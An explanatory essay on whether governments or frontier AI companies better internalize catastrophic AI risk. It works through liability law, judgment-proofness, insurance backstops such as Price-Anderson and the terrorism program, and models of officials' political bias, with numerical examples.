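# Whether states internalize catastrophic AI risk better than companies do

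## What does it mean to internalize a risk, and why might states do it better than companies?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. Many researchers and some of the companies' own executives think these systems could cause very large harm. Someone might use them to build a biological weapon or disable power grids and banks, or the people running them might lose control of them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, ranging from a disaster that a rich state could pay for, to one that no state could pay for, to human extinction.

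Economists have a standard reason to expect companies to take too much catastrophic AI risk. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but the harm could be many times larger, so its owners can keep the gains from a risky bet while other people bear most of the losses. People who accept this argument often add that governments should make the decisions, or even build the systems, because a state bears the consequences of whatever happens on its territory. Whether they are right about governments depends on who inside the state decides and what that person stands to lose.

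### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, used commuting as an example in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. People choosing whether to drive or walk to work mostly weigh the money, time and exercise well, because they bear all three themselves. But the exhaust fumes and the danger of hitting a pedestrian fall largely on strangers.

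To internalize a cost is to count it in one's own decisions, either because one will bear it or because someone will hold one accountable for it. A fuel tax makes drivers count the harm from exhaust fumes, which affect many people slightly. The prospect of a lawsuit makes them count the harm of hitting a pedestrian, which is large and easy to trace to the driver. Internalizing a cost differs from being kind, since a considerate driver slows down near a school even without a law, and some executives may take more care than their incentives require. A person or company can also internalize only part of a cost. Weil wants the head of an AI company to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world", which amounts to counting all of the harm.

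### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. This allows thousands of strangers to put money into a business that none of them controls. But if the company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims cannot pursue the shareholders for the rest. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

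The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to behavior. A person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000 treats it exactly like an accident costing $30,000, since $30,000 is all that anyone can take. In symbols, let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *L* the loss if one happens, and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimizes

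*x + p(x)L*.

An injurer who is indifferent to risk as such, and who must pay for any accident regardless of fault, minimizes

*x + p(x)y*

instead. With *y* smaller than *L*, each extra dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves the world, and the injurer stops too soon. If *y* is small enough, the injurer takes no care at all.

Shavell distinguishes two failures. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, when it should have built something else. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely. A negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires, can reduce the second failure. Taking proper care removes all liability, so even an injurer who could not cover the loss may find it worthwhile. But a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that still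 happen, so the rule does little to stop people from taking up a dangerous activity.

Insurance alone doesn't solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne. Shavell therefore considers compulsory measures: mandatory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for shareholders or parent companies, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. He finds a weakness in each. For example, mandatory insurance may make customers even less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions, and a safety regulator has to know which rules to write.

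### A worked example

Suppose a project has a 95% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 5% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected gain is 0.95 × $100 billion, or $95 billion. The expected harm is 0.05 × $10 trillion, or $500 billion. On average the project leaves the world $405 billion worse off, so nobody should run it.

Whether somebody runs it anyway depends on two fractions. The harm share is the fraction of the expected harm that a given decision-maker counts, and the gain share is the fraction of the expected gain. A decision-maker who counts the whole gain refuses only if

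harm share × $500 billion > $95 billion,

which means a harm share above 19%. A company worth $1 trillion can lose a tenth of the $10 trillion, so it counts 10% and goes ahead.

| Decision-maker | Harm share | Expected harm counted | Expected gain counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth $1 trillion | 10% | $50 billion | $95 billion | Proceeds |
| Company worth $1.9 trillion | 19% | $95 billion | $95 billion | Indifferent |
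| State that counts everything | 100% | $500 billion | $95 billion | Refuses |

The same figures illustrate Shavell's second failure. A safety measure that costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 4% would be worth about $101 billion to the world, with $100 billion coming from expected harm avoided and $1 billion from the slightly better odds of success. The measure would be worth only about $11 billion to the trillion-dollar company, so the company would decline to buy it.

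The gain share matters just as much. If customers rather than shareholders receive half the benefit, the company counts only $47.5 billion of gain and its threshold drops to 9.5%, so with a harm share of 10% it refuses. A president or a chief executive can therefore be reckless either by ignoring losses or by having an unusually large share of the gains.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (Reuters, 2026) put the company's value at about $2 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the close. For a project that risks $10 trillion in harm, a company worth $2 trillion would have a harm share of 20% and narrowly refuse, while one worth $1.3 trillion would have a harm share of 13% and proceed. It would be odd for a decision about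 that much harm to depend on which share count is right. Market value is also mostly a forecast of future profits, which a disaster would destroy. The prospect of that loss deters the owners, but the victims could not collect the lost value as compensation.

### How well the problem describes AI companies

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem with AI companies' incentives. He considers whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each could, but many start-ups could not, and he considers Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, a doubtful case. Anthropic's valuation has risen since then, which strengthens his point for liabilities of that size.

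It does not help much at the scale of the worked example. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could be worse. Insurers could not make up the difference, because by Trout's figures all American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, a ninth of the harm in the example. Anthropic has warned investors in its share prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

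Trout's more fundamental objection is that the injurer in Shavell's model cares only about the money in hand today, whereas real executives also care about future profits, keeping control of their companies, and things that have no price. He guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. He thinks the race for market share does more damage, because work on rare disasters wins few customers and a company that pauses for it falls behind, and that overconfident founders make this worse. If he is right, capped losses explain only part of corporate carelessness, and a decision-maker with unlimited losses, such as a government that thinks it is in a race, could still be careless for the other reasons.

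### Making companies pay for near misses

The best-known legal proposal aimed at repairing companies' incentives comes from Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law lets people sue for injuries other than broken contracts, and it ordinarily awards compensation for harm that has already happened. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation is not feasible. He told Filan that these "practically non-compensable" harms include extinction, a collapse that also brings down the courts, and damage too large for any company or insurer to cover, such as a million deaths.

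Weil's remedy is to charge for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an AI system injures somebody, and the evidence shows that releasing it also carried, in Weil's illustrative figures, a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and a one in a million chance of human extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and, with eight billion people alive, about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, the figure Filan gives for American regulators, the two risks are worth about $81 billion. The court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect these risks. It would add more if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger risks, and less if the accident and the larger risks had little in common.

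Juries would not have to get these sums exactly right. Weil wants executives deciding whether to release a system to expect to pay, on average, for the danger they create, and they would still expect this if juries erred in both directions. He would also drop the requirement that a defendant acted with malice or recklessness, hold developers liable without proof of negligence, and require them to carry insurance. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk in which he would defend the same proposals, with insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities.

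*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises four objections. American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so may violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Small accidents that resemble the large ones may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the resemblance inconsistently. A company facing such unpredictable damages might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety research.

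The rarer the accidents, the larger each award must be. If only one release in ten leads to an accident that anyone can sue over, the award must be ten times as large to keep the company's expected liability the same. In the case above that is $810 billion, most of the value of a trillion-dollar company. If accidents are rarer still, the award exceeds the company's whole value, so the company can't pay it in full and the judgment-proof problem returns. The method works best when frequent small failures precede disasters, and nobody knows whether that will be true of AI.

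Friedman proposes pooling the liability. When one frontier company cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the excess, each in proportion to how risky its own business is. In the worked example, the trillion-dollar company would still count only the trillion dollars it could lose, so its harm share would stay at 10%. But its competitors would now have money at stake in its decision, which would give them a reason to watch and restrain it.

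### The case for states

All these schemes try to make a company behave as if it had more to lose than it has. A state seems to have more to lose already. People rarely write the argument out, but it comes to something like this:

1. A state cannot walk away from harm on its territory.
2. A state pays for relief and rebuilding after a disaster, whoever caused it.
3. A state's leaders answer to the people whom the disaster hurts.
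4. Therefore a state counts more of the harm than a company would, and will be more careful.

The first premise is fairly strong. When a company fails, its owners write off their shares and its engineers find other jobs. A country has no equivalent of bankruptcy that would let it leave behind a poisoned region or a million bereaved families. But the premise covers only harm within the country's own borders, and a pathogen or a rogue computer program could spread beyond them.

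The best authority for the second premise is Trout's 2024 paper, which holds that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from victims or refuse to rescue a vital industry, so they are exposed to the disaster whether or not they agreed to insure it. This exposure may not restrain them much, since the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues that governments respond to political costs rather than to money leaving the treasury. The third premise requires voters who can trace a disaster to a decision, and leaders who are still in office when it happens. Short terms make it uncertain that they will be.

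Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because "the state" covers three different parties: the treasury, which pays; the officials, who decide; and the population, which lives or dies with the result. The first premise is about the population and the second is about the treasury, but the conclusion is about how careful the officials will be. Only the third premise connects the officials to the other two parties, through whatever voters, courts or colleagues can do to an official who gets it wrong.

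The state in the bottom row of the table, which counts all $500 billion, is therefore an idealization, because it assumes an official who treats every dollar of harm to the country as a personal loss. Real officials might count the harm to the treasury, to their own careers, or to the people who voted for them, and each of these gives a different harm share. If a government counted the whole gain but only the harm to its own budget, it would make the same choice as the company if a $10 trillion disaster would cost that budget less than $1.9 trillion.

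Companies have a similar split between shareholders, executives and the firm's own accounts. A fair comparison of companies and states would consider how much of the harm the person making the decision takes into account in each case. The usual comparison tends to set a real company, whose losses are capped, against an idealized state whose officials have perfect incentives.

### Regulator, developer, insurer

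The strength of the case for states also depends on the government's role in an AI project. As a regulator, it decides whether someone else's project may proceed. Its officials have no shares in the project, so their gain share may be low, although tax revenue, jobs and national prestige can raise it. As a developer, it runs the project itself or hires a contractor to do so, and the officials in charge want the project to succeed much as a company's executives would. The same government may therefore be less careful with its own projects than with those it regulates.

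As an insurer of last resort, the state pays for losses that private parties cannot cover. This can lead to what economists call charity hazard, in which people take less care because they expect a government to rescue them. Trout lists it among the forces that distort companies' incentives. If executives expect the government to keep their company alive after a disaster, they stand to lose even less than the company is worth. The state's role as insurer therefore gives the treasury a reason for caution but weakens the company's. A government can counter this, but only if it acts, either by charging companies in advance for the risk it carries, as Trout proposes, or by using its regulatory powers.

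People easily confuse these roles. In an online discussion of whether the American government should run a project to build human-level AI, one participant thought government more inclined than companies to care about externalities, and wrote that "the current problem is ignorance, not indifference". The other partly agreed. He replied that government was "better-incentivised to mitigate negative externalities on their population" and might one day employ as many people who understood the danger as the companies did, but did not yet. He added that the loudest American message on AI was about staying ahead of China. Neither questioned whether the incentive exists, even though the project would have made the government the developer, the role in which its officials would have the most to gain from continuing.

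In the worked example, indifference means counting only a small share of the harm, while ignorance means misjudging the 5% chance of disaster. A state that counted all the harm would still go ahead if its officials believed the chance of disaster was below about 1%, because the expected harm would then not exceed the expected gain. The trillion-dollar company, which counts a tenth of the harm, would go ahead at anything below about 9%. So officials who count all the harm but believe the risk is 0.5% will approve the project, while executives who count only the trillion dollars their company could lose but believe the risk is 10% will cancel it. Better incentives help only a decision-maker who also has a fair idea of the odds, and the people with the most direct knowledge of frontier systems mostly work for the companies.

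### Three sizes of catastrophe

The state's advantage also depends on how bad the disaster is. Friedman gives the cost of Hurricane Katrina as $125 billion. A trillion-dollar company could in principle lose that much and survive, so its incentives may be adequate for harms of this size, provided the courts make it pay. The state has a clearer advantage once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The $10 trillion in the worked example would strain even the United States, at roughly a third of a year's national output, but the country could borrow against decades of future taxes and a company could not. The second premise matters most in this range, where the damage is more than a company could pay for but within a government's means.

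No state could cover the losses from a larger disaster. If it killed a large part of the population, or left the courts, banks and tax offices unable to function, the government would have neither the revenue nor the working institutions to compensate anyone. Once the government was ruined, further harm to the population would not add to its financial losses. The state would then be in the position of Shavell's injurer, whose assets are smaller than the loss. Its officials might still fear such a disaster more than any other, but for reasons other than the expense.

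After extinction, there would be no government to pay compensation and no victims to receive it. Trout concedes in a footnote to his plan for government insurance that in the face of existential risks "governments are also judgment-proof". There would also be no voters left to punish the officials who allowed it. Weil told Filan that destroying the world is bad for the person who does it, but that nobody feels this in proportion to the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilization. He was talking about AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to government officials, who would lose their own lives just as executives would.

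## How much of a catastrophe's cost falls on the public treasury?

The second premise in the case for states was that a government pays for relief and rebuilding after a disaster, whoever caused it. This is mostly true, and it is the best financial reason to expect governments to be cautious. A government's fiscal exposure is the spending and lost revenue a disaster would cause, whether or not the law requires the spending. A government could try to limit this exposure by announcing that it will rescue nobody, but few people would believe it.

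A government's promise not to rescue anyone after a disaster would be useful if companies believed it, because they would buy more insurance and take more care. But once a disaster had happened, keeping the promise would mean leaving injured people without help and perhaps letting the banking system fail. Companies can foresee that the government will give in, so the promise does little even beforehand. Trout therefore regards governments as implicitly exposed to the cost, and he cites the historian David Moss on their long record as insurers of last resort.

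A government that will pay anyway has reason to settle the terms in advance. It can make the industry contribute, which lowers the public bill, and charge for the risk, which offsets some of the carelessness that an expected rescue encourages. The United States has such arrangements for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

### Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what the owners of nuclear plants owe the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current terms. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a single-reactor site. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Friedman's plan to pool liability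 among AI companies would work similarly, except that riskier companies would pay more.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds a possible 5% surcharge and puts the whole fund at about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act does not specify a source for the money. No American accident has come close to the limit. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which produced the most claims, led to payments of about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to step in. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear more than $42 billion.

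After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude terrorism from business policies. In 2002 Congress set up the terrorism program, requiring insurers to offer the cover and promising that the federal government would share large losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays nothing until the industry's losses for the year reach $200 million, and each insurer first absorbs losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would therefore bear $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

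Once total losses in a year reach $100 billion, the federal terrorism insurance program stops paying, and so do insurers that have already absorbed their 20%. The program could cover some cyberattacks that terrorists carry out with AI. It would not cover an accident at an AI company, because the law applies only to acts by people trying to coerce the population or the government. The program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted in June to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). By late September the Senate had passed its own seven-year extension, but the two bills still differed on important thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

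These sums are small compared with the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, which is nearly a thousand times the nuclear fund and 160 times the limit on the terrorism program. Congress spent trillions of dollars on pandemic relief although no such program required it to, which supports Trout's point about implicit exposure. It also means that governments usually have no prior agreement with anyone about who will pay for the largest disasters.

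### Charging for the risk

The American government has a poor record of charging sensibly for the risks it carries, which is not what one would expect if exposure made governments careful. Trout points out that nuclear operators' fees for federal protection depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. The terrorism program recovers its money after an attack through surcharges on business insurance policies, including those of customers who bought no terrorism cover. Neither method rewards a firm for being more careful than others.

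Trout proposes a better scheme for AI, in which developers of the largest systems would pay the government a fee for each training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The fee would depend on how likely experts thought a disaster was. The government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, and would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. In theory, honest answers would earn the most, provided that most other respondents were honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so the government could ignore a company's own answer when setting that company's fee.

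In the worked example from the previous section, a project had a 5% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and its trillion-dollar owner could pay for only a tenth of that. A fee covering the other $9 trillion would be 5% of that amount, or $450 billion. The company's expected gain was $95 billion, so it would cancel the project. The fee would also correct the company's incentive to spend on safety. The $20 billion measure that cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 4% was worth $11 billion to the company and $101 billion to the world. With the fee in place, the measure would save the company another $90 billion, making it worth $101 billion to the company as well.

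The scheme depends heavily on the survey, and Trout acknowledges that its method needs more testing. If the experts thought the chance of disaster was 0.5% when it was really 5%, the fee would be $45 billion and the company would go ahead.

### What a budget-minded minister would decide

Suppose a finance minister who cares only about the government's budget makes the decision. The government in the previous section counted the whole gain but only its own losses, so it could easily be reckless. A treasury, however, receives only the tax on the gain. If the government takes a fifth of all income, it receives a fifth of the gain from a successful project and bears a fifth of the harm from a disaster that destroys income, so the minister's gain share and harm share are both 20%.

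The minister therefore compares an expected gain of $19 billion with an expected loss of $100 billion, and refuses. A tax rate of 10% or 40% would change the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the minister would still refuse any project that was bad for the country as a whole. If the government also pays for a tenth of the harm through relief spending, the expected loss rises to $150 billion and the expected gain doesn't change. The minister would then refuse even some projects that were worth the risk to the country.

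This is a strong argument, and it does not apply to a company whose losses are capped. But the calculation works only if the harm is lost income that the government could have taxed, and in the worst disasters the harm is largely deaths.

At $10 million a life, as before, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, the harm in the example. Very little of this harm appears in the government's budget. If the average victim would have paid another $300,000 in tax, the treasury loses $300 billion, or 3% of the harm. The treasury's expected loss is then $15 billion, which is less than the expected gain, so the minister approves the project.

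| What reaches the budget | Expected gain counted | Expected harm counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the gain and a fifth of the harm | $19 billion | $100 billion | Refuses |
| The same, plus relief equal to a tenth of the harm | $19 billion | $150 billion | Refuses |
| A fifth of the gain, and the tax that a million dead people would have paid | $19 billion | $15 billion | Proceeds |

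The last result could easily change. Another $80 billion of hospital bills and emergency spending would make the minister indifferent, while savings on pensions for retired victims would have the opposite effect. A real minister would presumably be horrified by a million deaths, but not because of their effect on the government's accounts. The $16 trillion figure for COVID-19 also includes losses that don't appear in those accounts, since estimates of that kind put a money value on deaths and ill health as well as on lost output. If half of the $16 trillion were lost output and the government took a fifth of output in tax, it would lose $1.6 trillion in revenue, a tenth of the total.

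Fiscal exposure also has a ceiling, because a treasury cannot lose more than all its future revenue. Trout excludes existential risks from his financial argument for this reason. The ceiling is very high, though. Suppose the minister values all future revenue at $150 trillion, about 30 years of American federal revenue at $5 trillion a year. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, human extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. How large a chance of extinction would the minister accept for a project that gains $100 billion if it succeeds, and how large a chance would someone who counted the lives accept?

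A trillion-dollar company that keeps the whole gain would accept about a one in 11 chance of catastrophe. The minister, who counts $20 billion of the gain, would accept about one in 7,500. Someone who counted the whole gain and all the harm would accept about one in 800,000. Weighing the effects on the budget therefore makes the minister hundreds of times more cautious than the company, but still about a hundred times less cautious than the harm warrants.

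### A treasury that depends on AI

In the simple case, the minister decided sensibly because the government's shares of the gain and the harm were equal. A government can upset that balance by investing in the industry it regulates. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If it did the same with the AI company in the example, it would collect a fifth of the gain in tax and a tenth of the remainder as a shareholder, or 28% in total. Its share of the harm would rise only from 20% to 21%, because limited liability protects governments as it does other shareholders, and a tenth of a trillion-dollar company can lose at most $100 billion.

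The minister would still refuse this project, because the treasury's share of the harm, $105 billion, exceeds its share of the gain, $26.6 billion. But with the treasury now taking a larger percentage of gains than of harms, the minister would approve some projects that meant a slight net loss for the country. A bigger stake would widen the gap between the two percentages.

Loan guarantees could do more damage. If the government has guaranteed $100 billion of the company's debt, and the company would default without the project, then refusing costs the treasury $100 billion at once. Going ahead costs it an expected $86 billion, which is the $100 billion of expected harm minus the $19 billion of expected gain, plus $5 billion for the 5% chance that a disaster bankrupts the company. Going ahead is therefore cheaper for the budget. The guarantee moves the lenders' loss onto the government, which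 gives it a reason to keep the company in business even though the project is no safer.

A government can also depend on AI without owning or guaranteeing anything, if it has planned its spending around the tax revenue and growth that AI investment brings. If a regulator then halts a large project, the halt leaves a gap in this year's budget, while the disaster it prevents might never have happened and would have come later. How much this matters depends on how far ahead budget planners look.

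Governments have taken on risk before to encourage an industry. The Congressional Research Service describes the Price-Anderson limits on liability as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and the industry still considers them a prerequisite for building new reactors. Opponents call the limits a subsidy that shields the industry from the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters say victims get compensation faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. When Congress created the terrorism insurance program, it worried that a lack of insurance would delay construction and raise rents. In both cases Congress exposed the treasury to part of the risk because it wanted the investment, and with nuclear power that exposure helped make the investment possible.

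### Dollars and votes

The minister in these examples cares about the government's money, but Levinson argued in 2000 that most officials do not. He was writing about American constitutional law, under which courts can order governments to pay damages for violating people's rights and must order compensation when a government takes private property. Economists had defended these payments as a way to make governments internalize the harm they do, just as a factory that must pay for its pollution will pollute less. Levinson replied that politicians seek votes rather than profits, and that payments from the treasury do not lose them votes at any predictable rate.

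He illustrated this with a proposed regulation affecting ten citizens. It would benefit six of them by $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each, for a total of $12,000 in benefits and $16,000 in harm. If the government has to compensate the four in full and taxes everyone equally to pay for it, each citizen owes $1,600. The six still come out $400 ahead each, so they outvote the four and the bad regulation passes even though the government pays for all the harm.

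Levinson thought that compensation could even make matters worse, because people who expect to receive it have less reason to oppose the policy. The same could happen with AI. Generous relief after an accident would raise the cost to the treasury, which ought to make a budget-minded minister more careful. But it would also make the victims less angry, so the officials responsible would be less likely to lose votes, support, office or reputation. If officials care mainly about those losses, a state that always pays for relief might be less careful than one that sometimes refuses.

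The argument has drawn several replies. Gilles (2001), in *In Defense of Making Government Pay*, points to qualified immunity, a rule that protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In her view, the rule already excuses official conduct that does some good, so damages apply only to misconduct that has no social value and should not happen at all. Damages therefore do not have to be the right size. They only have to discourage officials somewhat, and she expects that they do.

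This may be right about police brutality, but it helps less with AI. Unlike police brutality, approving a powerful AI system can have large benefits, which would be lost under a rule that discouraged every approval. Officials need to judge which projects are worth the risk, so they need an incentive of roughly the right size. Levinson doubted that treasury payments could provide one.

A more practical reply is that politicians do care about the treasury's money, because money paid to claimants can't go to tax cuts or services that their supporters want. Claimants who think they were owed the money also won't be grateful for it. This would explain why a city such as Chicago has paid for risk managers and a legal department that fights claims hard. The reply seems good for payouts that come out of this year's budget, but it is weaker for a national government that can borrow several trillion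 dollars after a catastrophe and leave most of the repayment to its successors.

The size of a government also affects how far it internalizes the payments it makes. *Big Differences for Small Governments* (Serkin 2006) argues that towns and suburbs do internalize them. Homeowners dominate local elections, and property taxes fund most of the budget, so a large payout soon affects voters' tax bills and the value of their houses. Serkin worries that small governments are too cautious, since the prospect of a $500,000 judgment can deter a town from passing a regulation that would do more good than harm. But he accepts that Levinson's criticism gets stronger at higher levels of government, where organized interests have more influence and the cost is spread over many more taxpayers. By this reasoning, the criticism should be especially strong for a national government making decisions about frontier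 AI.

### Who pays when the police lose a lawsuit

These writers were all predicting how officials would behave. Schwartz (2016), in *How Governments Pay*, studied where the money comes from when someone wins a case against the police. Her earlier research had found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the more than $735 million awarded over six years, or roughly $150,000 in total. She then collected budget data from 100 cities, counties and states. Half of the police departments contributed something toward the cost of lawsuits against them, which was more than most scholars had assumed.

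However, some police departments that contributed to lawsuit costs faced little financial pressure. They received an allowance for lawsuits from the city or county, could not keep what they saved, and drew on the general budget when they overspent, so a bad year caused them at most some political embarrassment. There was little evidence that financial pressure changes how the police behave. Some officials told Schwartz that the cost of lawsuits motivated them to reduce risk, and others said they would have done so anyway.

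The strongest pressure came from outside insurers. Many small towns buy liability insurance, and after a run of lawsuits an insurer may demand changes in personnel or policy before it will renew the cover. Some departments that did not comply lost their insurance and closed, including some that had paid nothing toward the premiums. Insurers had this influence because they had money at risk and could shut a department down.

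A national government is the insurer of last resort, so no insurer can make it change its practices by threatening to refuse cover. Its lenders could demand higher interest if they thought it was running up dangerous liabilities, but they cannot dismiss an official or close an agency. Schwartz's findings are therefore more encouraging about AI companies than about states. A government that carried the companies' risks could refuse cover to a company that would not change its practices, as insurers did with small-town police departments.

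### When the government is the developer

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) applies Levinson's point to AI. He wants lawsuits to be the main way of restraining AI companies, but he thinks they would do little to restrain governments. Many governments have sovereign immunity, so people cannot sue them without their consent. Even a government that consented would be hard to deter, because its officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. If a state nationalized the leading AI companies as the technology became more powerful, Weil's remedy would lose most of its effect.

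American nuclear policy offers a precedent. Private contractors run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and their liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department can cover the entire amount, so the government pays for accidents at its own facilities. Because the contractors would not bear the damages, the law relies on penalties to keep them careful. The department can fine them for safety violations, although a nonprofit contractor's fine cannot exceed its management fee. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal charges.

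## Do officials personally bear more of the cost than executives do?

The threat of prosecution gives managers at nuclear sites a personal reason to be careful. A president or chief executive who approves a dangerous AI project may need one too, however much a disaster would cost the treasury or the shareholders.

Executives have far more money at stake than officials do. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, each of its seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $14 billion (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). The share sale in November also made fortunes for early employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, 2026). An American president earns $400,000 a year. But a founder with a large stake has more to gain if a gamble succeeds as well as more to lose if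 it fails, so the stake doesn't necessarily make founders more careful.

### Political bias

The economists Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), built a model of this problem to explain why leaders start wars that are bad for their countries. In the model, a war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth. The leader personally counts a fraction *a* of the country's losses (the harm share) and a fraction *a′* of its gains (the gain share). If the country has wealth *w*, the rival has wealth *v*, and the chance of winning is *p*, the leader goes to war when

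*a′ × pGv > a × [C + (1 − p)G]w*.

The left side is the leader's part of the expected spoils. The right side is the leader's part of the expected losses, which consist of the certain cost of fighting and the chance of having to pay the victor. Dividing both sides by *a* gives

*B × pGv > [C + (1 − p)G]w*,

where *B = a′/a* is the leader's political bias, the gain share divided by the harm share. A leader with a bias of 1 makes the choice that is best for the country, and one with a higher bias accepts some wars that the country should refuse.

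In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. Fighting costs each country a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. The expected spoils are 20 and the expected losses, including the cost of fighting, are 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 would attack.

Only the ratio of *a′* to *a* affects the decision. A leader who counts a millionth of the gains and a millionth of the losses makes the same choice as one who counts all of both. We can therefore infer little about whether a president or a founder will be more careful from the difference between the president's salary and the founder's $14 billion, although a person with almost nothing at stake may not bother to study the question.

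In the running example, the project has an expected gain of $95 billion and an expected harm of $500 billion, so a leader proceeds if the bias exceeds 500/95, or about 5.3, the inverse of the earlier 19% threshold. The trillion-dollar company has a bias of 10 because it counts the whole gain but only a tenth of the harm. A founder who owns 1% of the company and cares only about the value of those shares also has a bias of 10. The founder could gain $1 billion, a hundredth of the total gain, and lose at most $10 billion, a thousandth of the total harm.

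Founders also care about their freedom, their reputations and staying alive. The founder in the example would refuse the project if losing those in a disaster seemed as bad as losing another $9 billion. Giving money away would lower that figure. Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, though the pledge is voluntary and revocable according to the share prospectus. A founder who expected to keep only a fifth of the money would refuse if the personal losses were worth more than $1.8 billion. Such a founder seems likely to value their own life at more than that, so they might well refuse a project that could kill everyone, but it is less obvious that they would refuse one that could kill a million strangers.

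Jackson and Morelli list several things that can push a politician's bias above 1. A dictator may keep an outsized part of the spoils, a general may gain power, and an elected leader may find re-election easier during a war or have friends whose companies would profit from it. With AI, the equivalents might be a president who takes credit for an investment boom or a regulator who hopes to work for an AI company later. Fear of losing office after a defeat can instead bring a leader's bias below 1, which makes the leader too cautious.

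Voters who expect their government to bargain with a rival may pick a biased leader, one who is more willing to take risks than they are. In the example with two equal countries, a leader with a bias of 3 can make an unbiased rival pay 10 to avoid a war. But if both countries choose leaders with a bias of 3, they fight.

There is some direct evidence that officials respond to personal risk. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of Congress with draft-age sons to members with daughters of the same age, during the twentieth-century wars for which the United States used conscription. Having a draft-age son reduced support for conscription by 10% to 17%, and support recovered once the son passed the age limit. The effect is modest, given that these members' own sons could be drafted. An AI disaster large enough to threaten everyone would put the children of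 both officials and executives at risk.

### Dismissal, lawsuits and worse

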